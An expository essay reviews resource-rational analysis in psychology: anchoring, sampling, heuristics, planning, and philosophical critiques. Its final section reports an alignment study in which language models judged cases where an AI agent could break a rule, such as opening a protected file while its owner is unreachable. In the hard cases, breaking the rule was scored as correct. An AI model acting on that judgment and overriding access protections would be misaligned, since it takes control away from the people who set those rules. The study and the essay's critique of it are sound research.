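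Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this in two online experiments. Participants saw a bus timetable, ten earlier departure times and the time a passenger reached the stop, and predicted when the passenger would board. They could earn up to 100 points per prediction. In different blocks of trials, each participant lost 30 points for each second they took, lost 10 points for each unit of error, faced both penalties, or faced neither. The first experiment, with 24 participants after exclusions, gave no anchor. In the second, with 43, participants first said whether the passenger would leave before or after a stated time, which served as the anchor.

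For each person, the researchers fitted a straight line relating predictions to actual departure times. Its slope estimates what fraction of the distance the person covered from the starting guess to the correct answer. A slope of 0.4, for example, means someone who starts 10 minutes too low ends 6 minutes too low.

| Costs | Adjustment, no anchor given | Adjustment, anchor given |
|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
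| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |

In both experiments, people adjusted most when only errors were penalized and least when only time was, as the analysis predicts. They did this within a short session, under penalties the experimenters had invented, so evolution cannot have fixed the amount of adjustment in advance, and some faster process must respond to incentives.

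The percentages are harder to interpret. Departure times were partly random, so even an ideal predictor would have had a slope below 100%. When only time affected the score, making no adjustment would have scored best, yet people still adjusted by about a fifth. They may care about being right for its own sake. Almost any theory in which people try harder when accuracy is rewarded would also predict the general pattern. Lieder and colleagues note that with only two levels of each penalty, they cannot tell whether people vary their effort gradually or just switch between a fast mode and a slow one.

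In the second experiment, the anchors clearly influenced people, but most predictions probably didn't start from them. The low anchor was 3 minutes after the first bus was due, and the high anchor was 3 minutes after the second. On a route with buses 20 minutes apart, if people had started from these times and adjusted by about 30%, their average predictions would have been about 14 minutes apart. The actual averages across all routes were 10.0 and 12.1 minutes.

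### A newer test of anchoring

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested the role of time in four new studies with 898 participants in total. Unlike the earlier researchers, they registered their plans in advance. If anchoring results from stopping too soon, people with less time should stay closer to the anchor. None of the studies found this. The combined correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.045 to 0.086).

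The four studies differ in how much they can show. In the first, participants estimated the lengths of 30 rivers, and some participants had a limit of about two minutes. Most of those with the limit answered only 12 to 17 items, at roughly the same pace per item as everyone else, and they reported feeling no more hurried. In the second and third studies, which used new ways of answering, the anchoring effect largely disappeared. The fourth is the best test. Its 368 participants answered standard questions, such as the top speed of a house cat, after seeing a high or low answer that supposedly came from another participant. Those with a seven-second limit took 4.2 seconds on average, and the others took 9.9. Anchoring was strong in both groups and did not differ significantly between them.

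One could defend Lieder and Griffiths's approach by noting that Röseler and colleagues did not pay for accuracy, so participants may have had little reason to keep adjusting after the first few seconds, with or without a time limit. But the unhurried group spent more than twice as long on each answer, with no detectable reduction in anchoring. Röseler and colleagues doubt that the bus task measures anchoring at all, because it differs so much from the usual tasks. They recommend dropping the assumption that people adjust steadily in one direction. The random-change algorithm does not make that assumption, but it still implies that anchoring should fade with time.

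Other recent evidence is divided. Röseler (2024) found strong anchoring effects in three replications with 657 participants, and neither a distracting mental task nor a warning about the bias changed them. In *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes and pupils as they made estimates. They concluded that people adjust too little, but that an anchor also brings to mind information that agrees with it. The original model lacks this second process, so a revised analysis would have to add it. The evidence that costs affect effort in the bus task is currently better than the evidence that saving effort causes ordinary anchoring.

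### Deciding from very few samples

*One and Done* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) asks how many mental samples a person should draw before choosing between two options. Suppose one option has a 70% chance of being right and the other 30%. Someone who could work this out would always pick the first and be right 70% of the time. Someone who imagines a single outcome and follows it picks the first option 70% of the time and the second 30%, and is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Going with the majority of three samples raises this only to 61%.

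Additional samples also take time that could go to other decisions. Vul and colleagues calculated the best number of samples for an agent that tries to maximize its score per unit of time without knowing beforehand how uncertain each decision will be. The table shows results under their assumptions for an agent that gains a point when right and loses one when wrong. One unit of time is the time needed to draw one sample.

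| Samples per decision | Average score per decision | Score per 100 units if acting takes 5 | Score per 100 units if acting takes 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 5.6 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 5.0 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 4.3 | 1.71 |

They found that one sample is best when acting takes less than about 10 times as long as drawing a sample. (Lieder and Griffiths's later summary gives the limit as three times instead of the paper's 10.) If mistakes carry no penalty and acting takes less than twice as long as sampling, the best policy is to guess at random. Rules that stop sampling as soon as the evidence is clear lead to nearly the same numbers.

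This is a calculation about an ideal agent, and the evidence that people behave like that agent comes from other studies. In one, more than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories. Their average answers matched a model that weighs all possible sorting rules by their probability, but each person's answers to seven test objects looked like those of someone using only one or a few rules. Lieder and Griffiths add that in repeated choices, people come closer to always picking the better option as the money at stake increases, which fits the prediction that higher stakes justify more samples. But the theory's predictions depend on the ratio of acting time to sampling time, which Vul and colleagues varied in their calculations without measuring it in people. The result also doesn't justify snap judgments about rare and important choices, where a mistake does far more harm than a few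 seconds' delay.

### A heuristic found by computer

A stronger test is to derive a heuristic that nobody has described and then look for it in people. Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths (2017), in *An automatic method for discovering rational heuristics for risky choice*, used a computer to search for the best ways of choosing between bets. Each bet paid different amounts depending on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Participants knew the probability of each colour, but each payoff stayed hidden until they clicked on it, so the clicks recorded which payoffs each person looked at and in what order.

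The computer treats looking up each piece of information as a computation with a cost, and searches for the policy with the highest expected payoff after costs. The search rediscovered several known heuristics and found a new one, SAT-TTB, which combines satisficing with "Take-The-Best", a rule that relies on the most important piece of information. A person using SAT-TTB checks the bets' payoffs for only the most probable colour, and chooses the first bet that pays enough. The search selected SAT-TTB when stakes were low and one colour was much more probable than the others.

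A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose payoffs range evenly from 0 to 25 cents, one colour has a probability of 91%, three others have 3% each, and looking at a payoff costs half a cent in time and effort. Learning what a bet pays for an unlikely colour can change the bet's expected value by at most 0.03 × 12.5, or about 0.4 cents, so those payoffs are never worth checking. For the likely colour, it is worth checking bets until one pays at least about 20 cents. Someone who follows this rule will sometimes miss the best bet, but checking every payoff would cost more than it gained.

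According to Lieder and Griffiths, a follow-up experiment confirmed that people use SAT-TTB specifically on problems where it is optimal. This is better evidence than explaining a well-known bias, because the prediction came first. Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) then compared people with computer-derived heuristics on a wide range of such problems, in an experiment about ten times larger than any earlier one of its type. People adapted their strategies to the problem and generally used their resources well, but they tended to gather too little information and did not always fully exploit a problem's structure.

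### Planning

Planning is harder to study because most of it can't be observed directly. In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues made it observable with a similar clicking task. Participants planned a route through a set of locations and clicked to reveal the reward at each one, so every click counted as a step of planning. The researchers could then compare each click, and the decision to stop clicking, with the optimal strategy for the task.

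People's planning achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, but their individual steps agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. Both can be true because many departures from the optimal strategy lower the overall score only slightly. In the earlier example of an answer that improves with computing time, stopping after 12 seconds instead of the ideal 16.1 still yields 96% of the best net value. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence that people follow the optimal strategy, and step-by-step agreement is a stricter test.

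*Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) later came to a similar conclusion. People changed how they planned when the task changed, and the optimal model described them better than any single heuristic did. The study also found systematic departures from the model, which the researchers suggest may come from mental limits they have not yet identified. In a doctoral dissertation, Felso allowed for such limits by adding several personal costs to the model, such as a cost for looking further ahead. This version explained people's planning better than simpler ones did. It is less clear how far the estimated costs reflect a person's real limits and how far they compensate for errors in the model.

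### Gathering too much evidence

In some perceptual tasks, people take too long to answer. In a typical experiment, participants see a cloud of moving dots and judge whether more are going left or right. They set their own pace and try to earn as many points per second as they can. In the usual model, a participant adds up the evidence for each side and answers when the difference reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold makes answers slower but more accurate.

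Suppose each glimpse of the dots favours the correct side 70% of the time, and the rest of a trial takes as long as 20 glimpses. Someone who answers as soon as one side leads by two glimpses is right 84% of the time and needs 3.4 glimpses on average. Waiting for a lead of four raises accuracy to 97% but takes 9.3 glimpses on average, so the person earns about 9% fewer points per second.

Researchers have calculated the best threshold for this kind of task, and Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more evidence than that threshold requires. Perhaps participants dislike being wrong more than the points reflect. That would explain why they gather too much evidence here, but it does not easily explain why people choosing between bets gathered too little.

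## Method, hypothesis or norm: what resource rationality claims

After seeing the results, a researcher can add an explanation such as a dislike of being wrong. How much this matters depends on what the researcher is claiming. Resource rationality can be a method for discovering how the mind works, a hypothesis that people use their limited resources well, or a norm for how they ought to think. Evidence for one may do little to support the others. Lieder and Griffiths published their account with 25 commentaries and a reply, and much of the argument there is about which of the three they meant.

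### Fitting the limits to the behaviour

As a method, researchers can assume that people use their resources optimally in order to choose which mental mechanisms to test first. The assumption can help even when it is not quite true. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev compares this to studying runners. Few people run 1,000 metres at exactly the best pace, but hardly anyone would try to sprint the whole way, so measuring how fast muscles tire helps to explain a runner's pace.

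Researchers risk choosing the limits to suit the behaviour. In the earlier example of anchoring, eight adjustments were optimal when each carried a penalty of 3 points. Stopping after two is also optimal if the penalty is between about 14 and 19 points. Any stopping point is optimal under some penalty, so a good fit is no evidence that the person stopped at the right time.

Sometimes researchers invent several limits that could explain the same bias. Suppose two independent events have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The chance of both is 0.16, but people often give a much higher figure, as if they had averaged the two numbers and got 0.5. Sanborn, Zhu, Spicer and Chater list three explanations for biases of this sort. Averaging may be more accurate than multiplying when a person's probability judgments are noisy. People may represent probabilities in a way that resembles the mathematics of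 quantum theory, which reduces how much they have to represent. Or they may imagine only a few cases to save time. Under each explanation, people are rational relative to a different limit, so researchers cannot tell which is right by assuming rationality. They need experiments for which the explanations predict different results.

Bates, Sims and Jacobs would restrict the choice by expressing every limit as a limit on how much information a mental system can carry. Lieder and Griffiths reply that this leaves out limits on how much computation a person can do with the information. They recommend measuring limits independently and, where that is impossible, judging a model by results it was not designed to explain. Such a test could use the person who stopped after two adjustments. If the penalty for errors doubles and nothing else changes, this person should make four or five adjustments,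 and the model does not fit someone who still makes two.

By 2020 researchers had done some of this, but not much. The heuristic SAT-TTB passes the test of prediction, because a computer derived it before anyone looked for it in people. Independent measurements were rarer. Lieder and Griffiths concede that researchers often have to estimate limits from behaviour, which can make their models hard to refute, and Rahnev notes that very few papers test models with no adjustable numbers. According to Cvetomir Dimov, many of the successful applications depend little on mental limits. He attributes the slow progress to the difficulty of measuring any one mental process, since even a simple experiment involves several at once. He suggests taking limits from ACT-R, a computer model of the whole mind that can account for behaviour in hundreds of tasks but lacks a theory of emotion.

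Dimov also suggests working backwards, by assuming that behaviour is optimal and asking what limits would make it optimal. This is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses about limits, and Lieder and Griffiths welcome it. But limits inferred this way cannot be used as evidence that the behaviour is optimal.

Children may offer a better test, because their mental resources grow in ways that researchers can estimate. Young children often combine sources of information poorly. Bejjanki and Aslin report that six- and seven-year-olds combined them as well as adults did when the task was simple enough, which suggests that the children had the right method but too few resources to use it on harder tasks.

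### Do people use their resources well?

The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus treated resource rationality as a claim about people and rejected it, arguing that computational limits do not explain many human errors. People drive drunk, hundreds have died taking selfies, and parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords. A person may recognize hundreds of faces from high school but forget where they parked three hours ago, and the theory does little to explain why the first is so much easier. Ordinary forgetfulness is also not an unavoidable result of how neurons work, since people can greatly improve their memory with practice and tricks such as imagining each item at a place along a familiar route.

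Lieder and Griffiths answer that human memory may be better suited to problems that mattered during evolution, such as finding one's way and dealing with other people, than to ten-digit numbers. On individual blunders, they say the theory concerns average performance across all the situations a person might meet. Deciding how long to think also takes effort, so even a resource-rational person will sometimes act too hastily or think for too long.

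Whether this reply works depends on how often an error happens and how much harm it does. Suppose it takes 10 seconds each morning to check that the stove is off, and someone who never checks leaves it on once in 1,000 days. If each lapse wastes an hour, never checking wastes an average of 3.6 seconds a day, so it is the better policy and the occasional lapse is not a sign of irrationality. If each lapse does damage that takes ten hours to repair, never checking wastes 36 seconds a day, and the person ought to check. So a single error cannot refute the hypothesis, but a pattern of harmful errors that an easy precaution would prevent is evidence against it. Drunk driving looks like such a pattern, because the danger is well known and a taxi is cheap by comparison.

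Rahnev approves of the method but raises a different objection, that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes turn it into a claim about how rational people are. They write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, yet also that people's decision mechanisms "appear to be surprisingly resource-rational". Rahnev points out that people fall short of the optimum even in simple laboratory tasks, and that doing well in such tasks would not show that they do well in ordinary life, which is far more complicated.

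In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths accept the distinction. They agree that successful models show only that the assumption of optimality is useful, and say that proving people rational was never the goal. They also concede that researchers may be leaving failed analyses unpublished, though they had seen no evidence of it. This is a good defence of the method, but it gives up much of what their article suggested about people. They had proposed, for example, that psychologists redefine "cognitive bias" as a departure from resource rationality, but psychologists could not apply that definition with any confidence until they had measured people's resources.

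Some errors are hard to blame on scarce resources. Mandelbaum, Won, Gross and Firestone describe cases in which evidence moves people in the wrong direction, whereas a lack of time or memory would be expected to make them respond too weakly. In a 1975 study, religious believers read a fake news article claiming that newly discovered letters proved the Bible fraudulent. Those who believed the article became more confident that Jesus was the Son of God. Lieder and Griffiths point to existing rational models of such effects. Mandelbaum and colleagues had already objected that these models assume people distrust the source, whereas these readers had believed the article.

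In their other example, a weight illusion, people lift a 250-gram box alone and then together with two boxes of the same size that weigh 30 grams each. They report that the single box felt heavier than all three. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people estimate volume and density separately, shift both estimates towards what is normal, and multiply them. Suppose a normal object has the volume of two boxes and a density of 200 grams per box. If people shift their volume estimates halfway towards normal and their density estimates a fifth of the way, the single box should seem to weigh 360 grams and the three together 307, as in the illusion. If they shift both halfway, the figures are about 338 and 379, and the illusion disappears. The explanation therefore works only if people are much less sure of the boxes' size, which they can see, than of their density. Someone would have to measure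 that before the explanation deserved much confidence.

### What people ought to do

Lieder and Griffiths say that they did not design resource rationality as a new standard for judging people, but elsewhere they call it "a more realistic normative standard". The philosopher Matteo Colombo quotes both remarks and finds the method convincing but the norm unsupported. The argument for the norm runs roughly as follows:

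1. People ought to maximize expected utility over the long run.
2. Nobody has a duty to think in a way that their brain cannot carry out.
3. So people ought to use the feasible way of thinking that has the highest expected utility, after subtracting its costs.

Colombo asks what gives the conclusion its authority. Philosophers defend expected utility theory by arguing, for example, that anyone with consistent preferences already follows it, that following it gives good results in the long run, or that people whose probabilities are inconsistent will accept bets that guarantee a loss. Colombo does not find it obvious that these arguments also support resource rationality. Lieder and Griffiths reply that the norm gets its authority from expected utility theory, because a resource-rational mind achieves as much utility in the long run as its limits allow.

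This reply is partly right. The long-run argument carries over fairly easily, since it already concerns policies that a person uses many times. The argument from consistency is less straightforward, because a person with limited resources will not always have consistent preferences. But an ideal adviser would, and would rank the person's possible ways of thinking by expected utility. The reply doesn't explain when falling short of the best way of thinking counts as irrational. Colombo asks how close is close enough. Lieder and Griffiths give no figure. They recommend judging people relative to their own goals, limits and surroundings, and stating exactly which norm one is using.

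The norm also applies to ways of thinking, which leaves open how to judge the resulting actions. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, imagines someone who books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. This can be a sensible way to choose, but the person may pass up an excellent $100 room six miles away and pay nearly $150 for a barely satisfactory one. Most theorists of bounded rationality follow Simon and call the booking rational because a rational procedure produced it. Thorstad objects that this requires the same verdict on the procedure and the action. He prefers to assess them separately, so that the person can have chosen sensibly and still booked the wrong room. That seems right, and it fits Lieder and Griffiths's definition, which covers mental mechanisms and not behaviour.

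A harder case is a person whose heuristic suited their ancestors but fails today. Suppose that eating sweet food whenever it is available gains 5 units of utility if a shortage follows and loses 2 if it does not. The rule gains 1.5 on average if shortages follow half the time, but loses 1.65 if they follow 5% of the time. Lieder and Griffiths allow the relevant environment to include the one in which people evolved, so by their definition someone who follows the rule today may be resource-rational. That could explain the behaviour well, but the rule is bad advice, because the first premise concerns this person's expected utility and they know that food will be available tomorrow.

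Christopher Kalbach, another philosopher, warns against this kind of inference from how evolution shaped the mind to how people should think. Lieder and Griffiths reply that they speak of the mind's functions only to help explain it. That is a fair answer for the method, but the norm has to be based on the person's present circumstances, so what they should do depends on what is feasible for them. Someone who can learn to stop eating when full should do so, but if the craving is too strong, the best feasible policy may be not to buy sweets.

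### Finding the best heuristic

Being able to use a procedure doesn't mean being able to find it. Anyone who knows a safe's four-digit combination can dial it in five seconds, but someone who has to try the combinations one by one will need about seven hours on average. It would be odd to call them irrational for not opening the safe at once. Similarly, a brain may be able to carry out the best heuristic even though no process could have discovered it.

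Lieder and Griffiths leave the discovery of resource-rational strategies to evolution, development and learning. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that this only shifts the intractable computation to evolution. They make the same objection to the theories that people choose from a toolbox of simple heuristics and that the mind consists of many specialized modules.

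Iris van Rooij, one of Blokpoel's co-authors, has also criticized the use of heuristics in such explanations. Many cognitive scientists propose that the mind computes some ideal function, discover that the function is intractable, and then say that people compute it with heuristics. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham call these explanations "dysfunctional" and recommend revising the account of what the mind computes. A heuristic that often gives different answers from the ideal function computes a different function. Van Rooij and Kwisthout examined five interpretations of the claim that people merely behave "as if" they were computing the ideal answer, and concluded that none avoids the problem.

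Lieder and Griffiths already allow for imperfect heuristics. This is enough for the method, since a researcher can calculate the best heuristic for a small laboratory task whether or not evolution could have found it. The hypothesis about people is harder to defend, because the earlier proof by Rich's group covered even sets of heuristics that are merely adequate, so one cannot assume that evolution came close to the best. It may have done so in the environments people faced, which could be much easier than the worst case, but that needs separate evidence. The norm's second premise needs to change so that only procedures a person could reasonably find or learn count as feasible.

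Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists who study simple heuristics reject the idea of "optimization under constraints". A person who weighed the benefit of each further piece of information against the effort of getting it might need more knowledge and computation than one who ignored that effort. Lieder and Griffiths reply that this objection applies to older economic models, in which people would have to do the optimizing in their heads. Their formula counts mental effort against a strategy, so a simple heuristic almost always scores better than such calculations.

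The two sides also differ over why simple rules work. Lieder and Griffiths emphasize that simple rules save effort, but a simple rule can also be more accurate than a complex one. Suppose someone has to guess the average commuting time in a town. Town averages vary around the national average with a standard deviation of 1 minute, and the error in the only local survey has a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The table shows the average squared error of four ways of guessing.

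| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Use the national average and ignore the survey | 1.0 |
| Use the survey alone | 9.0 |
| Give the survey its ideal weight, 10% | 0.9 |
| Overrate the survey and give it a weight of 50% | 2.5 |

Ignoring the survey is almost as good as the ideal method, and much safer for someone who doesn't know how accurate the survey is. Lieder and Griffiths can accommodate this, because their weaker standard averages a heuristic's performance over all the environments that fit what the person knows. But that average requires a probability for each environment, and Atmanspacher and colleagues doubt that anyone can assign trustworthy probabilities for decisions such as whom to marry or which job to take. In 2020, Lieder and Griffiths wrote that researchers had applied resource-rational analysis only to laboratory tasks with a simple and fully known structure,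 so this difficulty had not yet arisen.

### Approximating agreements in AI systems

The norm is easier to apply to machines, because engineers can choose how a machine makes decisions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to how AI systems should treat people whose values conflict. The paper starts from contractualism, which holds that people should act on the agreements they would reach under fair and ideal conditions. Working out such an agreement for every decision would take too much time and information. The paper therefore proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement, for example by following a rule, by simulating a negotiation or, in new situations that affect many people, by having people actually negotiate.

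In one version of the proposal, the system chooses the method m that maximizes

expected value of [Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x) − C(m, x)].

Here x is the arrangement that the method produces, Δu is how much each of the N people gains from it compared with no agreement, and C is the cost of using the method. Multiplying the gains favours arrangements that benefit everyone. Gains of 5 and 5 give 25, whereas gains of 9 and 2 give 18 despite their larger sum.

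Suppose a rule would give two people gains of 4 each at a cost of 1, and a simulated negotiation would give them 5 each at a cost of 6. The negotiation scores 19 and the rule 15, so the system should simulate the negotiation. If the gains are half as large, the negotiation scores 0.25 and the rule 3, so the system should follow the rule. This is as intended, since the formula is meant to favor low-cost rules when the stakes are low. But the formula is flawed because its choice can also depend on the units. Measuring the original gains and costs in units twice as large halves all the numbers, and the rule then wins by 3.5 to 3.25. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one of several possible versions, and a usable version would have to remove this dependence on units.

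They also tested four language models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. The models judged 240 cases in which an AI agent could break a rule, for example by opening a protected file when its owner was out of reach. In the 120 easy cases, breaking the rule would do more harm and bring a small benefit to one person. In the hard cases, it would do little harm and benefit everyone. Levine and colleagues told the models either to apply rules, to simulate a negotiation, to choose between these methods, or just to answer. Models that had to choose were told to simulate a negotiation only if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate.

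Applying rules took little computation but gave many wrong answers in the hard cases. Simulating negotiations gave almost perfect results and took the most computation. Choosing between the methods was intermediate in both accuracy and computation, and helped the smallest model, o4-mini, most. Models that just answered used very little computation and were still reasonably accurate, though less so in the hard cases.

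The experiment shows that instructions can make a model put in more effort where it helps, but it is weak evidence that the resulting decisions are good. Levine and colleagues set the correct answers themselves, using the same standard of mutual benefit as in the negotiation instructions. Breaking the rule was correct in every hard case and wrong in every easy one, so a model that only compared the benefit with the harm would probably have scored well without negotiation. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that future tests need a wider range of moral conflicts and a more representative set of cases. Those tests should include unusual, high-stakes cases in which most people would gain from breaking a rule but the person it protects would refuse.
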